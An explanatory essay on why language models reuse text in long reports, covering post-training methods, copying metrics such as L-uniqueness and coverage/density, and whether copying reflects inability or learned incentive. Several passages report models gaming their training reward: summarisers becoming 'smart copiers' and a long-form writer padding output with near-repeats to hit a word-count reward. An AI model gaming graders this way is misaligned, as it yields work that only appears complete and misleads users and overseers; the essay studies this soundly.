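# Why language models copy in long-form writing: inability or learned incentive

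## How models are trained to write, and the question about copying

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. People now use these models to write reports, stories and reviews that run to many pages, and the models sometimes reuse existing text when asked for something new. Suppose someone gives a model forty pages of notes on flood defences and asks for an original report in eight sections. The report looks finished, but its third and fourth sections are passages from the notes with a few words changed and new headings added. The fifth section makes the same points as the second, in the same order and with the same example.

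Both faults count as copying, which means reusing existing wording or content, verbatim or rearranged, where the task called for new text. The source may be the prompt, the model's earlier output, or its training data.

The flood report is invented, but commercial products behave in much the same way. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, studied "deep research" systems, which search for sources and then write up what they find. They report that these systems frequently lean on a few sources and repeat the same content across sections with superficial rewording. A language model that grades a whole report often misses this, so they had one compare paragraphs two at a time. On a scale where 4 means no redundancy, four commercial systems averaged between 3.15 and 3.71. One duplicated section would hardly lower the average, though, because most pairs of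 paragraphs in any report have little to do with each other.

Newer models transcribe their prompts too. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven models arithmetic problems scattered through long documents and examined the working each model wrote before its answer. All seven copied more from the prompt as the documents grew. In the model that copied most, at the longest document length, more than half of all ten-token runs in the working came straight from the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The models weren't asked to make their working original, so this is evidence that they tend to transcribe, but only indirect evidence about how they write reports.

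### Predicting the next token

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the whole process as this one loop. The loop has no separate outlining stage, so any plan is in the text so far or in the internal computation behind each prediction. The text so far includes the user's notes and the model's own earlier sections, and these affect every later prediction.

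The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

To produce text, the software must choose a token using these probabilities. Always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, produces what the guide calls "boring, repetitive text". The software could instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, but the vocabulary holds so many unlikely tokens that together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent. Most systems therefore use a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of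 0.5 turns these into about 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 turns them into about 67% and 33%. Changing the temperature can make a model repeat itself more or less without changing its abilities or training, so any fair comparison of copying has to keep the temperature constant.

### Post-training

A base model continues documents rather than answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling regulations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

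Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to get from the first behaviour to the second. The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Forty contractors helped write example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on these with the same next-token objective as before. SFT trains the model to imitate the examples, so it picks up whatever they have in common, including their layout and length.

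Next came a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number for quality. Its training data are comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had found that people struggle to give consistent absolute marks, so they asked people to pick the best of four answers instead. For two answers A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a person prefers A with probability

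$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

A lead of one point then means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these percentages match the choices people made. The scores can therefore reflect only what influenced those choices. If people never marked an answer down for copying a paragraph from the prompt, the reward model can't learn to do so from their comparisons.

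In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert points out that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, whereas reinforcement learning works on the response as a whole. Because the model has no supplied text to imitate, it can find ways of scoring well that no contractor demonstrated.

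Some of those ways are useless. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what its graders saw, and a long enough search for high scores will produce text unlike that. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable the new model makes its own answers than the starting model did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written needs a much higher score to offset its penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety, because without it the model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Some training recipes omit the penalty.

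The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers generated during training. It starts from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. For each answer, it divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under the starting model. Training raises this ratio for the better answer and lowers it for the worse one, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the ratio includes the starting model's probability, DPO has a built-in check on drift from that model. Reinforcement learning on a reward model and DPO are both forms of preference training, and neither can penalise a fault, such as copying, that the graders overlooked.

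Recent pipelines have more stages but the same basic structure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes base training followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. Much of the newest reinforcement learning rewards results that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Essays have no answer key, so the reward for long prose still depends largely on what a human or machine grader notices.

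### Asking a base model for a report

A base model given the prompt "Write a report on flood defences" may continue with a second assignment or the rest of a course page, because that is what often follows such a sentence on the web. To get a report, the user has to supply the beginning of one, such as a title and opening paragraph, or show a few requests with their answers, followed by the new request with its answer left blank. Researchers call the second method few-shot prompting. A post-trained model can write the report from the request alone.

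Prompting can change a comparison between models considerably. Graders preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt. Part of the apparent difference in quality therefore came from how well the prompt conveyed the task to the base model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the base model three worked examples and the post-trained model the plain request, so that a failure to follow instructions is not mistaken for a failure at the task itself. In a study of copying, however, each worked example also gives the base model more text to copy.

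### Two accounts of copying

On the capability account, models copy because they cannot reliably produce long, coherent, original text. The writer of a long report has to keep track of which points have been made and which are still to come. A model that loses track still has the notes and its own earlier sections in context, and is likely to continue with a passage from them. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents of up to 500 chapters and found that the output was far shorter than requested and varied widely between repeated runs. On a task of 100 sections, GPT-4o mini averaged seven sections and 959 words. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results show a real difficulty for those models but are a poor guide to the size of the shortfall in current systems.

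On the incentive account, models could write original text, but they copy because training rewarded text that is easy to produce and looks well structured. A grader sees headings and fluent paragraphs at a glance, but has to read the whole text carefully to discover that section five repeats section two, and has to read the notes as well to discover that section three came from them. A copied token takes about as much computation as a new one, but copied text is already probable and seldom wrong, so models learn to copy early in training. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in 2019, when their summarising models became what they called "smart copiers"; they had told graders to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction about copying.

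The incentive account also requires the model to have a latent capability, meaning an ability it does not show by default. Lambert's view of post-training makes this plausible, because he holds that a base model already has a great deal of ability and that post-training draws it out. However, he expects this to be true mainly of lighter post-training, and a model with unused abilities may still be unable to write forty original pages.

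How to improve reports depends on which account is right. If models copy because they can't do better, they need to be stronger or to have help with planning, such as an outline or a division of the work into parts, and penalizing copying more heavily would mostly produce shorter or less coherent reports. If they copy because training rewards it, the grading needs to change, and a stronger model trained under the old grading might only copy more skilfully. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives some idea of how much grading can matter. A small model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training under one grading scheme, but ended at 7.52 under a different training method, which used pairwise comparisons and a graded curriculum. However, the score counts repeated phrases, a much smaller problem than repeated sections, and the second method changed more than the grading.

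Both accounts may hold at once. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a base model to write at length by reinforcement learning, with part of the reward for reaching a target word count. A model can reach a word count by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a penalty for repetition, and the model still sometimes padded its text with slightly altered repeats. That is an incentive at work. Yet when they had the model plan before writing, its rating on their writing benchmark went from 668 to 1,221, which suggests that planning had been a real bottleneck. (The judge was another language model, and such judges can miss repetition.)

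Training examples can also cause what looks like inability. *LongWriter* (2024) attributed models' difficulty writing more than 2,000 words to the scarcity of long answers in their supervised fine-tuning data. When a program split the writing task into subtasks, off-the-shelf models produced more than 20,000 coherent words. Someone who favors the capability explanation could fairly reply that the program did the planning, which was the ability in dispute.

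Copying may also be a habit that models learn in pretraining, before any grader scores their writing. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, observe that next-token prediction often teaches models to reproduce snippets of their training data verbatim. To find such snippets, they gave models the first 64 tokens of web documents and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32 exactly. When a passage appears on many pages, its exact continuation is the best prediction, so pretraining teaches the model to reproduce it. Pretraining may also teach models to copy text from the prompt, since real documents often repeat themselves. If copying is such a habit, it would already appear in the base model, and post-training could weaken it, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

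## What counts as copying and how it is measured

Testing whether post-training increases or reduces copying requires a way to measure it, and researchers have used several. The measures differ in which source they compare the text against (the training data, the prompt or the model's earlier output) and in whether they detect rearranged text as well as verbatim copies. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) compared text from the early model GPT-2 with its training data and looked separately for verbatim copies, paraphrases and reused ideas. A section that repeats an earlier section's argument in entirely new words would count as a reused idea.

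Overlap alone doesn't show where a passage came from. A model could have taken a sentence about sandbags from the user's notes, a council website in its training data, or an earlier section of the report it is writing, and the sentence may appear in all three. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) searched a large archive of web pages for passages from chatbots' answers. It left out the part of each match that also appeared in the prompt, because a model asked to write about a saying quoted there will probably repeat it whether or not the saying is on the web.

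### Hard cases

Reuse counts as copying only where the task called for new text, so most of the difficult cases turn on what the task was.

Reproducing a famous sentence counts as copying if it appears without quotation marks or the speaker's name, but not if it is quoted and attributed, because a quotation has to keep the original words. Aerni and colleagues found that models often reproduced real quotations, especially in news articles, but attributed some to the wrong speaker or to no one.

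A programmer who asks for a standard software licence needs its exact words. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) reports that the largest model in Pythia, an open family of base models, produced a 64-token passage from the Apache licence that occurs about 45,000 times in its training data. This is verbatim reuse, meaning word-for-word overlap with an identified source above some minimum length. It is hard to say whether it is also copying, because the model was writing from an empty prompt and had no task.

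When a report has a fixed template, the instructions call for reusing its headings and standard paragraphs, but not last year's findings. Human writers also blur the line between template and content. Wikipedia's articles on the Boat Race, an annual rowing contest, are so formulaic that one 100-word passage appears 56 times in a training set drawn from the site. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) found that three different models trained on that set all reproduced the passage. A model that reused it when asked for another such article would be doing what the human editors did.

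A summary that copies a sentence from its source may still serve the reader well, unless the user asked for new wording or the model copied text instead of condensing it. Matching text may also be a stock phrase rather than a copy of a particular source. Aerni and colleagues found one match, "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", that many people could write independently, and another, "they had to be very careful not to let the German", that appears on only a handful of web pages. A search program counts both as matches of the same length.

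Some of the reuse that automatic measures count is harmless. Researchers usually correct for this by running the same measure on text that people wrote for the same task and seeing how much more the model reuses than they do.

### Measuring verbatim reuse

Most measures compare a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) with those in a chosen body of text, called the reference corpus. The simplest measure, which Merrill and colleagues call n-novelty, is the share of the text's n-grams that do not occur in the reference corpus.

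McCoy and colleagues made the first thorough study of this kind, using a set of analyses called RAVEN. They had four models, including GPT-2, continue passages for about 1,000 words and compared the output with the human continuations. They counted a run of words as a duplicate if it occurred in the training data, in the prompt or in what the model had already written. The models reused short runs more than people did. For the models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs longer than about six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text, but GPT-2 occasionally reproduced more than 1,000 consecutive words of its training data.

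The RAVEN paper also argues that a paragraph copied from a model's training data is coherent only because someone else wrote it coherently. A high coherence score therefore can't show that the model is able to write well unless the researcher has also checked the text for copying.

The n-novelty measure overstates the originality of text pieced together from copied fragments. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called L-uniqueness that counts words instead of runs. L-uniqueness is the share of a text's words that do not lie inside any run of L or more words that also occurs in the reference corpus.

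Take the twelve-word sentence "The river rose quickly and the old wall gave way before dawn". Suppose the reference corpus has only two documents, one containing "the river rose quickly and the town lost power" and the other "in 1953 the old wall gave way under the waves". At L = 5, the first document covers "the river rose quickly and the", and the second covers "the old wall gave way". Only "before" and "dawn" are left over, so the 5-uniqueness is 2/12, or about 0.17. At L = 6, the match with the second document is too short to count. Only the first six words still match, so the uniqueness rises to 6/12, or 0.5. From L = 7 up, nothing matches, so the uniqueness is 1.

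The Creativity Index adds up these values over a range of lengths. Lu and colleagues use L = 5 to L = 12, because for most texts uniqueness is close to zero at the bottom of this range and close to one at the top. For the example,

$$\sum_{L=5}^{12} \text{uniq}(L) = \frac{2}{12} + \frac{6}{12} + 6 \times 1 \approx 6.67,$$

out of a possible 8. A higher index means that less of the text can be assembled from existing pieces.

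L-uniqueness and n-novelty give the example sentence very different scores. The sentence contains eight five-word runs, three of which occur in the corpus, so its n-novelty at that length is 5/8, or about 63%. Most of the "new" runs are new only because they span the join between two borrowed fragments. The sentence's L-uniqueness is 17%, which more fairly describes a text made from other people's phrases. Shuffling borrowed sentences doesn't raise L-uniqueness much, because each sentence still matches the corpus wherever it is placed.

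Lu and colleagues also used the index to compare models before and after preference training, a comparison that comes up later.

### Measuring overlap with the prompt and within the output

When the source is a document in the prompt, a researcher can measure copying as the share of output sentences that appear word for word in that document. This works for models that copy whole sentences, as some summarising models do, but it counts a sentence as new if the model changes a single word.

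Two measures from *Newsroom* (2018), a large collection of news summaries, are less brittle. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to fragments shared with the article. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, which is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words. A ten-word summary with shared fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven shared words formed one fragment, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would be 4.9. A report on flood defences has to share many words with notes on the same subject, so density is the better sign of transcription.

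Repetition within an output needs separate measures because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, a model could write the same original sentence over and over. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares several. One divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams. Another compresses the text with the program gzip and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means more repetition. The paper applies these measures to collections of short summaries. In a long report, gzip would miss a section copied from 6,000 words earlier, because it can only match text within about the preceding 32,000 characters.

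L-uniqueness can also detect copying between sections of a report. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) computes it for each of a model's answers, using the other answers to the same prompt as the reference. Applying the same method to the sections of one report would detect a fifth section that reuses the wording of the second, but not one that only makes the same points in different words.

### Catching rearranged text

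The sentence "The old wall collapsed before dawn because the river had risen so fast" shares no five-word run with either document in the worked example, so it would score a perfect 8. It says almost the same thing as the sentence that scored 6.67.

To catch such cases, Lu and colleagues added a second kind of match based on word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, so that "collapsed" is closer to "fell" than to "sang". Their program compares two fragments by ignoring words such as "the" and "it" and finding, for each remaining word in one fragment, the nearest word in the other. It averages these distances, repeats the process in the other direction and keeps the larger average. The fragments match if that average is below a threshold.

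Including these matches widened the gap between people and models. In fiction, the human Creativity Index was 52% higher than the models' when only verbatim matches counted and 103% higher when both kinds did. Some of the models' apparently original wording was therefore close to existing text. But the method ignores word order, so while it catches reordered phrases, it also sometimes matches phrases that mean different things, such as "the river flooded the town" and "the town flooded the river".

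Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compare longer stretches, from 50 to 500 tokens, in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. For each output, they retrieve the 100 most similar passages from the model's entire pretraining corpus, then score each stretch against the closest of them. They divide this score by the typical score for human text of the same kind and length, so 1 means the stretch is as close to the corpus as human writing usually is.

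When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one small model answered that it isn't harmful. The answer scored 4.88 for copying, nearly five times the human level, but many web pages must contain the same short statement of fact. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems also scored high, because there are few ways to write them. Measures of meaning can't easily distinguish copying from agreement. For example, two honest reports on the same flood should have much in common even if neither copied the other.

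### What else changes the score

The choice of human baseline can reverse a result. Merrill and colleagues repeated RAVEN's comparison on a training corpus about thirty times larger. They first used the same sort of baseline as RAVEN, documents held out from the training collection, and Pythia looked more novel than people at every length. This was because a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data. When they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the corpus was complete, Pythia was less novel than people beyond four tokens. At ten tokens, 93% of Pythia's runs were new, against 98% for people. McCoy and colleagues had found models more novel than people at long lengths, and larger models and more data may also explain part of the difference between the two studies.

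A reference corpus that lacks some of the training data makes a model look more original than it is. Lu and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, whose training data was newer than their web corpus and partly private. They had three open models write a substitute corpus and found that human fiction scored 30% higher against it than GPT-4's did. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing more than human writing does. The result is weaker evidence of copying, because models could share stylistic habits without sharing a source. For this test, the researchers summed uniqueness only from L = 5 to L = 7, so the highest possible score is 3 instead of 8 and these scores aren't comparable with the others.

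The amount of copying a study reports depends just as much on the minimum match length. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) ignores matches shorter than five words because so many occur by chance in ordinary language. Aerni and colleagues found that the count falls steeply as the minimum rises. Almost every answer they tested contained a 30-character string from the web, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

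Output length affects measures of copying and repetition. An output with fewer than L words can't contain a match of length L, so it scores as fully unique even if it duplicates another text exactly, which could happen with short bullet points. A longer text has more chances to contain at least one long match. Long texts also tend to look repetitive because common words and phrases recur. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a set of news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37, where a higher ratio means more repetition. The same journalists wrote both, so the difference isn't evidence about their originality.

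Most studies of copying use outputs of 1,000 words or fewer, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on long-form writing. Lu and colleagues, for example, capped the models' text at 288 tokens, a few paragraphs. A copying rate measured on one page may not hold for forty pages, where the model has far more of its own text to copy.

The effect of sampling settings on measured copying varies between studies. When Merrill and colleagues lowered Pythia's temperature to 0.5, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%. Aerni and colleagues, who tested post-trained models, found a negligible difference between temperatures of 0.7 and 0.

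### How often ordinary answers reproduce web text

Aerni and colleagues measured how much existing text chatbots reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave chatbots from 2024 nearly 3,700 ordinary prompts covering 15 tasks, such as travel posts, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. For each answer, they calculated the share made up of strings of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words) that appeared verbatim in ten terabytes of web text. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The true figures could be higher, because the web text ended in March 2022 and the models had newer and private training data.

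The amount of overlap with the web depended more on the task than on the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum contained no match. On average, factual writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing. This is a reason to expect more copying in reports than in the fiction used in many studies of originality, though some of the difference must come from standard ways of stating facts.

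The human baseline consisted of stories, film reviews and explanations that people had posted online after the models' training ended. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three groups, while the median for models reached 7.5%. The average overlap for human film reviews was still above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews that were at least 80% existing text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

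The models' overlap was almost twice as high when they wrote news articles about events in their training data as when they wrote about later events. The style of news writing was the same for both, so coincidence and stock phrases can't explain all of the overlap. Some matches were also too long to be either, such as the 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes that Claude 3 Opus reproduced.

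### New wording and good writing

A high novelty score doesn't mean the writing is good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction, half written by people and half by models. The writers made 8,618 judgements. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and struck the reader as original.

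Expressions whose wording was rare in the training corpus were more likely to be creative, but the link was weak. Among the quarter with the rarest wording, about 91% of judgements were that the expression was not creative. The writers found only about 7% of all expressions original, so a high percentage was to be expected. Conversely, a quarter of the creative expressions had less novel wording than average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", whose effect came from its place in the story.

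For the open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer wording also tended to fit the context worse, which was not true of the human writers. So if a model is pushed to avoid existing text and its novelty score rises, its writing may have become original or merely odd. The capability account predicts that it will become odd, and testing that prediction requires a judgement of quality separate from the novelty score.

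### Choosing a measure

The invented flood report from the previous section, which copies the user's private notes, shows what happens when the measure doesn't fit the source. The notes aren't on the web, so a search of the web would find few matches and give the report a high Creativity Index. Lu and colleagues may have seen a mild version of this. When they included more human-written sentences in the prompt, ChatGPT's index rose slightly, and they suspected that it was copying more from the prompt. (The rise was not statistically significant.)

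| Source of the copied text | Verbatim copies | Rearranged copies | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | L-uniqueness or 50-character overlap, ideally against the actual training data | Similarity of meaning, scaled to human text | Missing documents and stock phrases |
| The prompt | Coverage and density, measured against the prompt | A reader or language model comparing the output with the notes | Quotations and technical terms that the task requires |
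| The model's earlier output | L-uniqueness of each section against the others | A reader or language model comparing paragraphs in pairs | An average that hides one duplicated section |

Copying from the prompt or from earlier output is easier to measure than copying from training data, because the researcher has the whole source. This helps when studying long reports, where the notes and earlier sections are the most obvious things to copy. However, most published measurements concern training data.

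## What it means to be unable, and what it means to be trained not to

A copying score measures what a model did under one prompt, but the capability and incentive accounts disagree about what it could have done instead. If a model copies the notes on flood defences in twenty reports out of twenty, it may be unable to put them in its own words, or training may have made copying so likely that it hardly ever does anything else.

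### Succeeding when the model "tries"

Someone who never sings in company may be unable to sing or may just prefer not to, and the obvious way to find out is to get them to try. Philosophers have built a definition of ability on this idea, called the conditional analysis, under which a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt it to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, proposing that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

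They reject a simpler definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some prompt and sampling settings. That definition would count successes that don't come from the ability to do X. In their example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but he can't detect forgeries in general because he is only remembering the label he saw with each vase. Similarly, a model that recites a fine essay from its training data hasn't shown that it can write one.

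Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X if aiming at X explains it better than aiming at anything else, without assuming that the model has wishes or intentions. Changing the prompt tests this. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would still answer 57 after the change to 24, which shows that it wasn't adding.

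A rough version of this check would work on the flood report. A researcher could reword the notes without changing their facts. A model writing its own report should produce much the same text as before, while a model that is transcribing will pick up the new wording. The researcher could then ask for a report for engineers instead of residents, which should change an original report a good deal but a transcription very little. Because a model's reports vary from run to run, the comparison would need several runs of each version. Harding and Sharadin accept that the check is blunt, and that for some abilities every change to the prompt is relevant.

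They test a model by running many prompts under several settings, discarding the outputs that were not attempts, and counting successes among the rest. A transcribed report is not an attempt at new text, so it is discarded, and a model that transcribes every time leaves no outputs to count. Twenty transcribed reports are therefore no evidence of inability. The evidence has to come from reports that the model began to write afresh but that turned out incoherent, false, or copied after all.

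The last of these is hard to classify. If a model opens a section in new words but is copying the notes by the fourth paragraph, the section might be discarded as a non-attempt if it is tested as a whole, while testing each paragraph would show an attempt that broke down. Testing each paragraph seems fairer to the capability account, since a model that loses track would be expected to lapse this way.

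The distinction between trying and succeeding also applies to prompting methods. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly get a model to attempt the intended task rather than another, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts the task. By the same reasoning, telling a model to "use your own words" should affect whether it tries to write new text, and giving it an outline should affect how well it does so.

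On one view, preference training mostly changes how often a model does something, rather than whether it can. A model trained not to produce hate speech does so far less often, but clever prompts or a little further training bring it back, so the model never lost the ability. According to the incentive account, models can likewise produce original writing, but training has made them do so less often.

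One objection to this definition is that training might work so well that no prompt ever gets the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to call it able. Harding and Sharadin reply that the definition can also require the action to be practically available to the model. For a language model, they measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. Ability then decreases gradually as that probability falls, and any line between able and unable requires a probability threshold.

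### Latent and absent abilities

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model needs explicit training to acquire. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to the ones a network computes internally as it processes text.

Their experiments in mathematics show how much ability a model can have without using it. They gave the same questions to a small base model and to its post-trained version, and reduced the differences in internal activity to one direction for each layer of the network. They then translated these directions into the internal representation of a larger base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and added them as it ran, without changing its parameters. Its accuracy on a set of exam questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its own post-trained version. The directions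 were the same for every question, so they can't have supplied the answers. But a mathematics problem is short and has an answer to check, so this is only weak evidence about whether a model can write forty original pages.

Fine-tuning falls between prompting and full training. If a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough for a model to do a task, Harding and Sharadin count that as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

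"Can be brought out" also needs a number, because a model that picks tokens at random has some minute chance of producing any text at all. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

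$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, require a higher success rate before they count a model as able. If a model fails all 128 attempts, they can be fairly confident that its true success rate is below about 2.3%, and they treat any rate below that as inability. They count a model as able from 12.5%, which is an average of one success in eight attempts, and call rates in between transitional. A model with a success rate of 2% is therefore unable by their threshold, though the other paper would count it as able.

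The choice of threshold matters more for long tasks, because the success rates of the steps multiply. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem only 0.24% of the time, since $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time, and so goes from unable to able without having practised the whole problem. To test this, they trained models from three families on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the single steps predicted its success on the chain well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

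The same arithmetic suggests how a model could write one good page but not forty. If it writes a sound, original paragraph 95% of the time, it will write a hundred in a row only about 0.6% of the time. This calculation assumes that one bad paragraph spoils the report and that paragraphs fail independently, so it understates the chances of a model that can revise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Other researchers they cite hold that it only makes existing successes more frequent, because it can't reward a solution that the model never produces. Part of this disagreement is about what "new ability" means. A model whose success rate rises from 0.24% to 16.8% has gained an ability by Wang and colleagues' thresholds, although it could already do every step some of the time. Claims that training "unlocked" original writing should therefore include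 the success rates before and after.

The same average can also result from two different kinds of failure. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates them by running each task several times and reporting a ceiling, the share of tasks the model solves at least once, and a floor, the share it solves every time. Suppose a model writes four reports on each of ten subjects, and 60% of the reports are original. If all the reports on six subjects are original and none of the reports on the other four are, the ceiling and the floor are both 60%, and the model may be unable to write an original report on those four subjects. If two or three of the four reports on every subject are original, the ceiling is 100% and the floor is zero, so the model can write an original report on any of the ten subjects, but not reliably.

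### What a model tends to do

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. They have published test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and competitiveness, but none for copying.

Their method comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who point out that more of a capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. They model the chance of success as the product of two S-shaped curves:

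$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u-\theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest strengths that suit the task, and $a$ controls how sharply success drops outside that range. If there is no upper limit, the second curve is always 1, and the formula becomes a standard model of a capability, in which more is always better.

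Copying fits this description well. A model has to copy names and quotations to get them right, but if it copied everything, it would only reproduce its notes.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured tendencies on their own by using multiple-choice questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. The tendencies they estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and predictions were best when capabilities were also included. This approach is hard to apply to long reports, because the length that may bring out the copying also makes the task difficult.

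### A tendency that exists because of reward

A learned incentive to copy is a tendency to copy that exists because reward raised the probability of copied answers during training. The incentive account doesn't require the model to want anything. If a model copies for this reason, training the same base model with a suitably different reward should produce a model that copies less. Copying that the base model already did doesn't count as a learned incentive, however common it is.

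There is a formula for how far reward can raise a probability. In the usual form of preference training, the aim is the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for drift from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to a certain prompt, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities over answers, is

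$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the quantity that training tries to maximise can be rearranged as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

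The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so no policy does better than $\pi^*$. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

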